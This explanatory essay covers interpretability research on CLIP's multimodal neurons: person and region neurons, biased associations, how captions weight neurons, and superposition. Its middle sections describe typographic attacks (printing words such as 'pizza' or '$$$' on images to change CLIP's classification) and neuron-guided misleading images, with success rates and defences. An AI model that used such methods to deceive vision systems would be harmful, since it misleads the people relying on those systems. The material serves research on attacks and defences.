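Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Whether a person gets a neuron seems to depend partly on chance, and also on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly others react to them. The team collected the data in 2019, and they suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

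One neuron in RN50x4 responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Donald Trump. It also responds to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats and, more weakly, to people who worked closely with him, including Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

To study the whole range of activations, the team repeated the labelling experiment from *Curve Detectors*. They used a validation set from the same source as CLIP's training data, and had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme intervals of activation. Cammarata again labelled the images, about 650 this time, without seeing the activations. The plot shows what fraction of the images at each activation level belongs to each category.

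More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. "Related" covers more than pictures of Trump himself, so the result fits a neuron that responds to Trump as a topic at least as well as one that responds to him as a person.

The team then compared the neuron's response to Trump with its response to ten other public figures. They searched the web for each person "giving a speech at a microphone", kept the photographs that showed the face clearly, and recorded the median activation for each person. Because the scenes are similar, a response to podiums or microphones can't explain the differences. Goh and colleagues were struck by how closely the activations matched their sense of how strongly each person is associated with Trump. But other things in the photographs could have contributed. For example, a picture of Pence at a campaign event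 might contain a sign with Trump's name, which the network can read. Cropping the photographs to the faces would show how much of the response came from Pence himself.

The neuron has its most negative pre-activations for musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. The labelled set contained only four images related to black or gay rights, so the team searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each. These images generally gave pre-activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols such as rainbow flags had a stronger effect than general ones such as a raised fist.

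The ReLU turns negative values into zero, so for a rainbow flag on its own, the neuron passes the same output to the next stage as for any other image that doesn't activate it. The inhibition can still lower that output if the flag is close to something that excites the neuron, because both contribute to the same sum.

### What the plots can miss

As with the curve detectors, this kind of plot shows how reliable the neuron's strong responses are (precision) but gives little information about how many images of the subject the neuron misses (recall). The problem is worse here because any one person appears in photographs much less often than curves do.

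Suppose that 100 images in a collection of a million show a certain politician. A neuron fires strongly for 60 of them and for five other images, so its precision is 92%. The remaining 40 pictures of the politician are among 900,000 images with activations near zero. If someone labels 30 images from that interval, the chance of finding any of the 40 is only about one in 750. Even if the interval contained 4,000 pictures of the politician, the sample would probably include none of them. The plot would look the same, although recall would have dropped from 60% to about 1.5%.

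The speech photographs partly address this, because the team chose them by subject before measuring the activations. But they are clear pictures of Trump's face at a microphone, so they don't show how often the neuron misses him in a crowd, in profile or in an unfamiliar style of drawing. An image search may also favour typical pictures.

### The East Africa neuron

RN50x4 has three neurons that respond to different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues had feared that a model trained on English captions would represent Africa in even less detail, but they found that it represents Western countries in much more. They estimate that about 4% of the model's region neurons respond to Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Combinations of neurons may still distinguish individual African countries.

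Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for the East Africa neuron, again without seeing the activations. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national associations, including maps, television networks and mobile phone companies. Medium activations were much more common, and most of them seemed to follow ethnicity. Pre-activations were negative for people of non-African descent and for symbols of other countries, such as the British flag. Military vehicles and handguns produced many of the most negative values.

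Goh and colleagues suggest that the difference between medium and strong activations reflects how much each clue reveals about where a photograph comes from. A person's appearance is weak evidence, but it appears in almost every picture of people. A flag is much stronger evidence but much rarer.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from the region. People of a certain appearance are in 50% of the region's images and 5% of others, and the region's flags are in 2% of its images and 0.002% of others. Then about 1% of the images with such people come from the region, compared with about half of those with a flag. But such people appear in about 5% of all images and the flags in 0.004%, so appearance, the weaker clue, is present more than a thousand times as often.

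On ordinary photographs, the neuron's activity depends largely on what people look like, although its top images suggest that it responds to national symbols. A label based only on the top images would miss this behaviour, which matters to anyone worried about how a model treats ethnic groups.

Another problem with the label is that the plot's caption identifies the neuron as the one that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and Ghana is in West Africa. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate the differences between the three neurons. A feature visualization for another of them, which they call South African, contained the word "Imbewu", and they had to look it up to learn that it is the title of a South African television drama. Labels for such neurons depend on what the labeller knows, which was hardly a problem for curve detectors.

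A similar plot for a "mental illness" neuron showed less of a break. The neuron responded most strongly to words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and less strongly to sad or stressed faces and pictures of drugs. Many photographs of pets, travel and sport gave negative pre-activations.

### Associations with ethnicity and religion

Some neurons combine subjects in ways that reflect prejudices in the training data. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compares the last neuron to earlier incidents in which photo-tagging systems made the same association, and calls those incidents unacceptable.

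Goh and colleagues checked whether the link between terrorism and Islam was limited to one neuron. They recorded the activations of the whole layer for images of written words and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. They compared the resulting vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. The value for "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, higher than for any other word that did not contain "terror". Subtracting the average is important because all the images show black letters on a white background. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because of their shared appearance.

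This is good evidence that the network associates the words, but it does not show how the association affects the network's decisions. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for a sensitive subject could even be useful. For example, one neuron responds to hate speech and sexual content, and it might help the network match hateful images with captions that refute them. Goh and colleagues treat such neurons as warning signs that can help researchers find biases they had not thought to look for.

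### How far the comparison with the brain goes

CLIP's neurons and the human ones both respond to a subject across very different images, but they may differ in how they respond to everything else. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented each stimulus 30 times, instead of the six used in 2005, to compare the strength of individual responses. When two pictures of the same person both excited a neuron, the strength differed significantly in only 20% of cases, compared with 35% for a picture and the written name. They describe the neurons as nearly binary, with similar strong responses to some stimuli and almost none to the rest. CLIP's Trump neuron, by contrast, has a wide range of intermediate responses.

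This difference may partly depend on the choice of pictures. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* reports graded responses in some human neurons, and argues that earlier studies could easily have missed them because their pictures were so varied. Its own pictures came from narrow categories, such as insects or clothes. A fairer comparison would use the same large set of closely related images for patients and CLIP, but patients can view only a few in a session.

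Human neurons also respond to associated subjects, but apparently to few of them. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) used web searches to estimate how closely subjects were related. When a neuron responded to more than one subject, those subjects were usually related. But a neuron that responded to one picture had only about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated one, compared with 1% for a weakly associated one.

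A human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, take this as a sign that the association came from personal experience, since a neuron for the cast as a category should have responded to all of them. CLIP has no exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but it has one for *Friends* that fires for her. CLIP learned from captions written by millions of people, so it is not surprising that its neurons follow widely shared associations.

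The human associations can also change quickly. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, taught patients to connect pictures of people with pictures of places. Within a few trials, many neurons that had responded to one picture in a pair began to respond to the other. CLIP's weights do not change after training, so its neurons cannot learn new associations from being shown such pairs.

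Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the human neurons represent concepts. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier to arrange 500 pictures by visual similarity. They found that 89 of 874 neurons responded to pictures in a particular region of this arrangement, and these pictures sometimes came from several categories. On this account, some apparent concept cells may respond to shared visual features.

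Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar account of neurons for faces, given in a related study also with Cao as first author. They object that the study showed each picture only once, set a weak threshold for what counts as a response, and found responses too late to reflect early visual processing. Responses to written names are also hard to explain by visual similarity. However, names excite only some of the neurons, so each account could be right about different cells.

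### A concept or a cluster of associations

Goh and colleagues avoid calling CLIP's neurons "concept neurons" because they think the term encourages people to read too much into what the neurons represent. They prefer to compare them to topic features in language models, which respond to words that tend to occur in similar contexts. They describe a person neuron as responding to many things associated with a person, and most strongly to the person.

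The evidence mostly supports this view. The "Spider-Man" neuron responds to ordinary spiders, whereas a neuron for the strict concept would respond only to the hero, in any form. A neuron for angels also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map, which are linked to angels through spelling but aren't part of the concept. In a comparison of images of whole words, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs".

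The neurons also respond to the meanings of words, not only to their spelling. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat", which look different but have related meanings. The team found no such responses to the meanings of words in non-Latin scripts, although text in Chinese or Arabic activates the corresponding region neurons.

A label's accuracy therefore depends on how strongly the neuron activates. Above 30 standard deviations, "Donald Trump neuron" is a good description if it includes his symbols and slogans. At lower levels, the neuron responds to a wider political circle, so treating every activation as a response to Trump would often be wrong.

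Most of the people that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. The network represents them by combining several neurons, often for related subjects, including some that respond only weakly. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Mike Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence.

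## How CLIP uses its multimodal neurons

Goh and colleagues also studied the path from the multimodal neurons to the score that CLIP gives an image and a caption. The images that excite the Trump neuron don't show how much it contributes to this score, because later steps could give its activation almost no weight or other neurons could cancel its effect. The path is short, so it is easier to analyse than the dozens of layers before the neurons.

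### How a caption becomes weights on neurons

CLIP's score depends on the angle between the image's vector and the caption's vector. Goh and colleagues approximate it as

logit = x_imgᵀ W x_text / (‖x_img‖ · ‖x_text‖)

The logit is the raw score before conversion into probabilities. x_img lists the activations in the last convolutional layer, one per neuron, and x_text is the vector the text side computes from the caption. The fixed matrix W has a row for each vision neuron and a column for each number in x_text. The double bars mean the length of a vector.

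The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations when the caption is fixed, and a weighted sum of the caption's numbers when the image is fixed. For a given caption, W x_text is a list of weights, one for each vision neuron, so the caption works like a small classifier that needs no training of its own.

Suppose the vision side had only three neurons, for cats, grumpy faces and beaches, and the text vector had two numbers, for the animal and its mood. Let the rows of W be (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The caption "a grumpy cat" has the text vector (1, 1), which W turns into the weights 3, 2 and −1. "A cheerful cat" has the vector (1, −1), which gives the weights 3, −2 and −1. For an image with the activations 4, 3 and 0, the numerator is 18 for the grumpy cat and 6 for the cheerful one. The lengths are the same for both captions, so "a grumpy cat" fits the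 image better.

The formula ignores where things are in the image. CLIP reduces the neurons' maps to one vector by averaging over positions, with weights that depend on the image. This step is as simple as the formula assumes only if every position has the same activations, because the weights then make no difference. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is somewhat extreme, but they expected it to capture the right structure and tested some of its predictions.

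Increasing a neuron's activation can lower the score even when its weight is positive, because it also increases the length of the image vector, which is in the denominator. In the example, the image vector has a length of 5, so its score for "a grumpy cat" is 18/5 = 3.6, leaving out the constant length of the text vector. If the grumpy neuron's activation rises from 3 to 8, the numerator rises to 28, but the length rises to 8.9 and the score falls to 3.1. The image now matches grumpiness so strongly that it matches a cat less well.

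Goh and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, fixing one vision neuron and searching for the text that matched it best. They made small changes to a string and kept those that raised the score. The text for a "happy" neuron contained "smile" and "happiness", and the text for an "incarcerated" neuron contained "inmate" and "corrections". This method checks a neuron's label without using images. But Goh and colleagues picked these examples from a set of 28, so the examples don't show how often the labels and the texts agree.

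### Three neurons for each ImageNet class

Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet to see how the neurons could support classification, and forced most of its weights to zero. The classifier used an average of three neurons per class, or about 3,000 weights for the 1,000 classes, compared with about 2.6 million if every class used every neuron in the layer of RN50x4.

The classifier ranked the correct class among its top five for 56.4% of images. This is poor by modern standards, but random guessing would succeed for only 0.5%. Many classes share neurons. A bird neuron gives evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, another neuron for guitars, violins and banjos, and an underwater neuron for a less conventional group of water-related classes.

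This arrangement roughly follows WordNet, the hierarchy of words from which ImageNet takes its categories. Goh and colleagues suggest that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems, since CLIP was not given this one. A simpler explanation is that CLIP learned the hierarchy from captions, because people often write "bird" under a picture of a magpie.

The classifier shows that a few neurons carry a lot of usable information about an image's class, but not that CLIP itself relies on those neurons. The researchers trained the classifier's weights and chose a method that favours using few neurons. If ten neurons carry similar information about birds, the method may keep one and drop the rest.

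### Combining neurons for emotions

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how CLIP represents the remaining emotions, Goh and colleagues took the words on a "feeling wheel", a chart used in psychology, and put each into three prompts, such as "i am feeling" followed by the word. They computed W x_text for every prompt, then used sparse logistic regression to pick the few neurons whose weights best distinguished each emotion word from the others.

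Some of the results look like simple sums:

| Emotion | Combination of neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | Success + grumpy |
| Bored | Relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | Soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | Question mark + heart |
| Surprised | Celebration + shock |

Neurons for objects and periods of time contribute too. "Powerful" includes a lightning neuron, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012. Other combinations reflect stereotypes, for example an overweight neuron in "confident" and a neuron for Asian culture in "pressured".

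Goh and colleagues checked the sums by running CLIP on a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the top neuron for each emotion. The score for the corresponding word increased. This intervention uses the network's own final steps instead of the approximation. However, it tests only one neuron at a time, so it does not show that success and grumpiness together match "jealous" better than either does alone. A blank image also contains little else that could change the neuron's effect on the score. In a photograph with many other things in it, the same increase could lower the score, as it did for the grumpy cat.

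The sums also simplify the weights behind them. The regression keeps what distinguishes one emotion word from another, so it would drop a face neuron with a large weight for all of them. The team then removed by hand the neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words). CLIP may use those neurons to match an emotion word to an image that contains the written word, so a full account of the score for "jealous" would have to include them.

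The team also broke down all the emotion vectors into a few shared patterns. Two patterns roughly matched pleasantness and arousal, the main axes in much of the psychology of emotion, and seven nearly matched a standard list of emotion categories. But the calculation uses no photographs. The text side could have learned from captions alone that "lonely" resembles "sad", and W would carry that resemblance over to the vision neurons. Showing that CLIP recognises jealousy this way would require photographs that people call jealous, and a measurement of how much their scores fall without the success and grumpy neurons.

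This kind of analysis does not work for some subjects. CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but OpenAI could not break down its representation of the city into meaningful neurons such as "California" and "city".

### Typographic attacks

If the same neuron responds to an object and to the written word for it, then adding that word to a picture of something else should push CLIP towards the wrong answer. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting handwritten labels on household objects, and found that the labels often changed CLIP's classification. They called this a typographic attack.

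A larger test used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and a linear classifier on RN50x4, which had classified 74.2% of the images correctly without added text. Each image had the attack text printed on it eight times, always in the same font and at the same eight positions. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class.

CLIP gave a picture of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua, higher than for any other class. With the word "pizza" printed over the picture, CLIP gave pizza a probability of 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%.

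The team found nine effective attacks in two ways. For some, they looked through the neurons for those that seemed sensitive to particular text. For the rest, they tried short class names until they found ones that worked. The success rates for four of the attacks vary widely:

| Target class | Added text | How the team found the text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | From a neuron | 7.59% | 95.4% |
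| Great white shark | shark | From class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | From a neuron | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | From a neuron | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives 97% for the most successful attacks, slightly above the highest rate in this table. Even the lowest rate is far above the share of images that would show a piggy bank in a balanced set of 1,000 classes, which is about one in 1,000. But the team selected these attacks because they worked, so the rates don't show how often a randomly chosen word would change CLIP's answer.

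The team also showed CLIP colour names printed in the wrong colour, such as the word "green" in red, and had it classify the images by colour. People are slower and less accurate at this task, which psychologists call the Stroop effect. CLIP made errors very often. This fits with its colour neurons, which respond both to a colour and to its name.

### Single neurons or the ability to read

The attacks could succeed even if no single neuron were important, because a network that reads text could spread the meaning of "pizza" over hundreds of neurons. The idea for the attacks did not depend on single neurons either. According to the contributions note in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford proposed the attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images.

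The colour test does little to separate the two explanations. It relied on captions, and CLIP's training rewarded matching a written word to a caption that contains it. A model with no colour neurons might therefore also choose "green" for the word "green" written in red ink.

The ImageNet attacks are more informative because the linear classifier doesn't use captions. It learned its weights from photographs, so the word "trash" can raise the score for waste containers only by changing activations that the classifier uses for photographs. Written words and photographs must therefore share part of the representation. In another attack, the string "$$$" doesn't name the target class, piggy bank. The team chose it because neuron 1330, the finance neuron, responds to both the string and piggy banks. Inspecting the neuron thus allowed the team to predict a successful attack that few people would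 have guessed from the list of classes.

This still doesn't show how much of the effect passes through the finance neuron. If the added text raises the piggy bank score by 12 points, the neuron might contribute 10 of them, or only 1, with forty weaker neurons contributing the other 11. The success rate would be the same in both cases. One could distinguish them by holding the neuron at its value for the original image while adding the text, and counting how many attacks still succeed. Goh and colleagues do not report this experiment.

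The neuron behind the "trash" attack also responds to necklaces, which suggests another test. If this neuron caused most of the attack's effect, writing "trash" on an image should also raise the score for necklaces, unless other neurons distinguish the two classes.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* reports multimodal neurons in a language model that receives images as input, and finds that changing their activations can remove a concept from the caption the model writes. This is direct evidence that the model uses these neurons, but that model differs from RN50x4 in structure and training.

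### How neurons affect the output in a transformer

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured what neurons contribute in the versions of CLIP that use a Vision Transformer. This type of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others, and its final value becomes the image's vector. The network's attention layers move information between tokens, using several parallel units called heads. Its MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately. Every layer adds its result to the tokens' existing values.

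A neuron can affect the output by several routes, and the two most obvious ways to measure its effect are misleading. The first measures what the neuron adds directly to the class token, but that contribution is tiny and nearly the same for every image. The second replaces the neuron's activation with its average and measures the change in output, but other neurons often carry the same information and compensate.

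Gandelsman and colleagues therefore followed the route from a neuron through the later attention heads to the output. They call this the second-order effect:

φ(I) = Σ p(i) · a(i, h) · P V(h) w

Here I is the image, p(i) is the neuron's activation at token i, and a(i, h) is how much the class token attends to token i in head h. The vector w is what the neuron adds to a token when its activation is 1. The matrix V(h) describes how head h transforms what it passes on, and P converts the result into the space that images share with captions. The sum runs over all tokens and all heads in later layers. Only p and a depend on the image, while w, V(h) and P come from the weights.

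In a 12-layer model called ViT-B-32, removing these effects did the most damage in layers 8 to 10. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves, it fell only to 52.3%. Some of the difference arises because the rest of the network can't compensate for effects subtracted at the output. The 29.6% figure therefore measures how much passes along this route, while 52.3% is closer to the accuracy the network would have without the neurons.

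Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with its average on the other images barely changed accuracy. Each neuron's effect also pointed mostly in one direction in the shared space. That direction captured only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9, but keeping only the part of each effect along it hardly changed accuracy. The remaining variance apparently mattered little for naming ImageNet objects, though it could matter for other tasks.

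Captions lie in the same space as a neuron's direction, so researchers can describe that direction as a weighted sum of texts. Many neurons mixed meanings. The words for neuron 2914 included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Luxury might connect several of these, but hardly the neck folds. The method needed up to 128 texts per neuron to recover nearly all of the original accuracy, so a short label leaves out a lot.

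Like Goh and colleagues, they used their findings about neurons to fool the model. They chose 100 neurons that help to separate two classes and collected words that these neurons associate with the wrong class. Other models then wrote image descriptions using these words and generated images from the descriptions. The images contained the right object together with unrelated things meant to mislead CLIP.

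| True class and intended mistake | Images out of 100 that fooled CLIP | With randomly chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as deer | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| Bird as frog | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship as car | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Ship as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Horse as car | 5.3 | 1.0 |

These success rates are much lower than those of the best typographic attacks, but they are better evidence that the choice of neurons matters because they were compared with results for random neurons. They were also higher than the rates for images made from words whose text vectors simply resembled the wrong class. In another test, the combined activation maps of 200 neurons picked out the pixels of a named object with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method. Both tests used groups of neurons, so they provide little evidence about any single neuron.

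### The route from written words to the output

Later studies of typographic attacks tried to find which part of CLIP processes printed words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the name of a wrong class on each image. At every layer, they trained one simple classifier on the class token to identify the object and another to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers tended to add both kinds of information, but MLP layers, which contain the neurons, tended to reduce them.

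They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the part of the image with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, attended to the text more than the others did. One of them also attended more to patches with watermarks or copyright notices in ordinary photographs, so it was not responding only to the artificial labels.

To test whether these heads matter, Hufe and colleagues changed how the class token's attention was divided between the token itself and the image patches. Shifting attention towards the patches made the attacks more effective, and shifting it towards the class token made them less effective. Switching off a set of at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on images with false labels by up to 22 percentage points, and lowered it by less than one point on the same kind of images without the labels.

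In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined the heads' outputs as well as where they attend. They trained a small network to split each head's output into a large set of features, and gave each feature two scores. The clarity score is the average similarity, as measured by CLIP, between the images that activate a feature. It is low when the images have only their text in common. The text attribution score measures how much the feature depends on patches that contain text. In late layers, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution, so the two scores mostly identify the same heads as the ones that read text.

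Liu and colleagues stopped the class token from taking information from the patches through those heads. They report these average accuracies for five CLIP models:

| Change to the model | Ordinary images | Synthetic attacks | RTA-100 attacks | Disentangling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 57.7% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Suppressing heads found by the *Dyslexify* method | 81.3% | 71.4% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
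| Suppressing heads with low clarity | 80.5% | 75.3% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Suppressing heads with high text attribution | 81.1% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 75.8% |

If the photographs behind the synthetic attacks were as easy to classify as the ordinary ones, the last method recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Written words and objects therefore reach the class token by largely separate routes, and a researcher can block one without much harm to the other. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists other defences that act elsewhere: a learned transformation of CLIP's output, retraining on attacked images, and an extra learned token in the caption. The transformation helps, which suggests that written words and objects remain partly distinguishable even in the output.

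These results favour the view that typographic attacks depend on a general ability to read. Suppressing the same few heads protects against many different words, so defending CLIP doesn't require finding a neuron for each target class. The multimodal neurons could still be where the two routes meet, and Goh and colleagues used them to find attacks such as "$$$". But the evidence from these heads doesn't show that a single neuron determines the outcome.

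### What happens before the multimodal neurons

Goh and colleagues do not explain how earlier layers build the multimodal neurons. They show what excites the Spider-Man neuron and how a caption can use it, but not how the network joins spiders, a costume and a written word in one unit. The account of curve detectors, by contrast, follows the weights from edges to lines to curves and ends with a working copy of the detectors.

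Studies of attention heads partly explain how CLIP reads text in general, but they examined a different kind of network from RN50x4. RN50x4 uses convolutions until its final averaging step, so it has no earlier attention heads to process written words. Gandelsman and colleagues traced neurons' effects on the output and left their effects on one another for later work.

To explain neuron 244 fully, researchers would need to identify the earlier neurons that respond to spiders, to the costume and to the letters, and show that each group excites neuron 244 through its own weights. They would also need to predict the effect of removing one group. If the groups act separately, cutting the weights from the letter detectors should end the neuron's response to the word "spider" but barely change its response to photographs.

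## Mixed neurons and missing features in the same networks

Both networks also contain neurons that no single label fits. In the sample of 50 CLIP neurons, nine were polysemantic. InceptionV1 has such neurons even in 3b, the layer that contains the best-studied curve detectors. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the neurons of early vision into groups but says that many in 3b are hard to describe. Some seem to be a step toward detecting animal body parts but still respond to many other things.

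### A neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, but calling it polysemantic requires ruling out a cue that the two share. Cat eyes and headlights can both look like a pair of bright spots, so the neuron might just detect such pairs.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* rejects the idea that the neuron responds only to paired spots. If it did, images optimised to activate it would consistently contain paired spots and little else. Instead, the whiskers and chrome in these images are parts of a coherent cat's head or car front, so the researchers concluded that the neuron computes "cat or car".

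Whiskers appear in an optimised image only if they raise the activation, and headlights have no whiskers. Paired spots therefore can't be the whole explanation, though they could still contribute to both responses. There might also be a common property that people have no word for. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. The activation along it rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher calls the direction polysemantic.

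The neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way also compute an "or". Olah and colleagues found that, over three layers, mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other and then both excite these neurons. These neurons differ from 4e:55 in how people group the subjects they respond to, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) replace this judgement with a score and evaluate it on ResNet-50. They multiply three numbers: how cleanly a neuron's top images cluster, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters' subjects differ, as measured by CLIP. Because the score uses only top images, it could miss a neuron like the ResNet-50 channel that responds strongly to snow and weakly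 to dogs.

### The car detector in 4c

A circuit for cars gives the clearest evidence about how mixed neurons arise. One neuron in 4c detects cars using neurons in the previous layer that respond to car parts. Its weights are larger for wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and for car windows at the top, much as a circle detector is built from curves in particular positions.

Olah and colleagues report that in the next layer, 4d, the car signal goes to a number of neurons that mainly seem to detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than to another neuron for cars alone. Someone who looked only at 4d would find several dog detectors that, oddly, also respond to cars.

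Layer 4c separates cars from dogs, and layer 4d then mixes them again. Olah and colleagues infer from this that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the mixing wasn't forced by any difficulty in detecting cars. They suggest that the mixing, which they call superposition, saves neurons for more important tasks.

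### Three features in two neurons

An invented example shows how two neurons can carry three features. Neuron 1 responds to spaniels and neuron 2 to terriers. The layer has no third neuron for cars, so a car excites both. Three neurons in the next layer then recover the features:

spaniel = max(0, n₁ − n₂)

terrier = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 10)

| Image contains | n₁ | n₂ | Spaniel | Terrier | Car |
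|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spaniel | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A terrier | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A car | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A car and a spaniel | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A spaniel and a terrier | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The scheme works without error when only one of the three is present. With a car and a spaniel, the next layer still detects both, but the car registers twice as strongly as it should. A spaniel and a terrier together produce the same activations as a car, so the later layers could not distinguish the two images. These errors are called interference.

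Interference does little harm if the features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. If each instead appears in half of all images, the figure is 57%, and the scheme is nearly useless.

Spreading a feature over more neurons also reduces confusion between features. A car feature spread evenly over n dog neurons has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.71 for two neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. With a hundred, a dog that activates one of these neurons produces only a weak car signal. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

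Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their small network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. When the features were usually nonzero, the network represented only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, beginning with the less important ones. In some cases two features took exactly opposite directions in h.

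Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were. With a ReLU and a negative bias, it can turn small amounts of interference into zero, just as the −10 in the car formula above does for a single dog. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur in a trained network, but they caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

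### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. Suppose there are only two features. Feature A gives two neurons the activations 3 and 1, and feature B gives them 1 and 3. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But a later layer can recover the features exactly, even when they occur together:

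A = (3n₁ − n₂)/8

B = (3n₂ − n₁)/8

The features don't interfere with each other here, because the network has no more features than neurons. They just don't line up with single neurons. The post gives two other possibilities. A network might represent some features non-linearly, or it might store information in a form that doesn't divide into features at all.

In small experiments that the post mentions in a footnote, networks tended to learn error-free solutions with mixed neurons even when they had more than enough neurons for an error-free solution without mixing. One might have expected them to avoid needless mixing, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons a privileged basis. Despite these results, the post's author thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the mixing in real networks.

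In the car circuit, layer 4d mixes features that 4c had separated, but this doesn't show that 4d was short of neurons. To establish a shortage, researchers would have to find more independent features in 4d than it has neurons.

### CLIP neurons whose subjects share letters

CLIP has stranger mixed neurons, including one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" because their subjects overlap superficially in one facet and then spread out in different directions. The overlap in the first example is presumably the letters "Phil".

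A conjoined neuron falls between the two cases considered for 4e:55. Its subjects do share a cue, unlike cats and cars, but the cue can't explain the responses in the other facets. Goh and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The neuron might be left over from early training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart.
- The network might still confuse the words in some conditions, such as very large type.
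- Storing features that already overlap in one facet might be an efficient way to pack them, which would make conjoined neurons a form of superposition.

They also haven't ruled out coincidence. Each subject has many aspects, so among thousands of neurons, some unrelated subjects will have something in common by chance. One could check this by listing the subjects of all the mixed neurons and counting how many pairs have similar names, then shuffling the subjects among the neurons and counting again. If the mixing is left over from training, saved copies of the network from early in training should confuse the words more.

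### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

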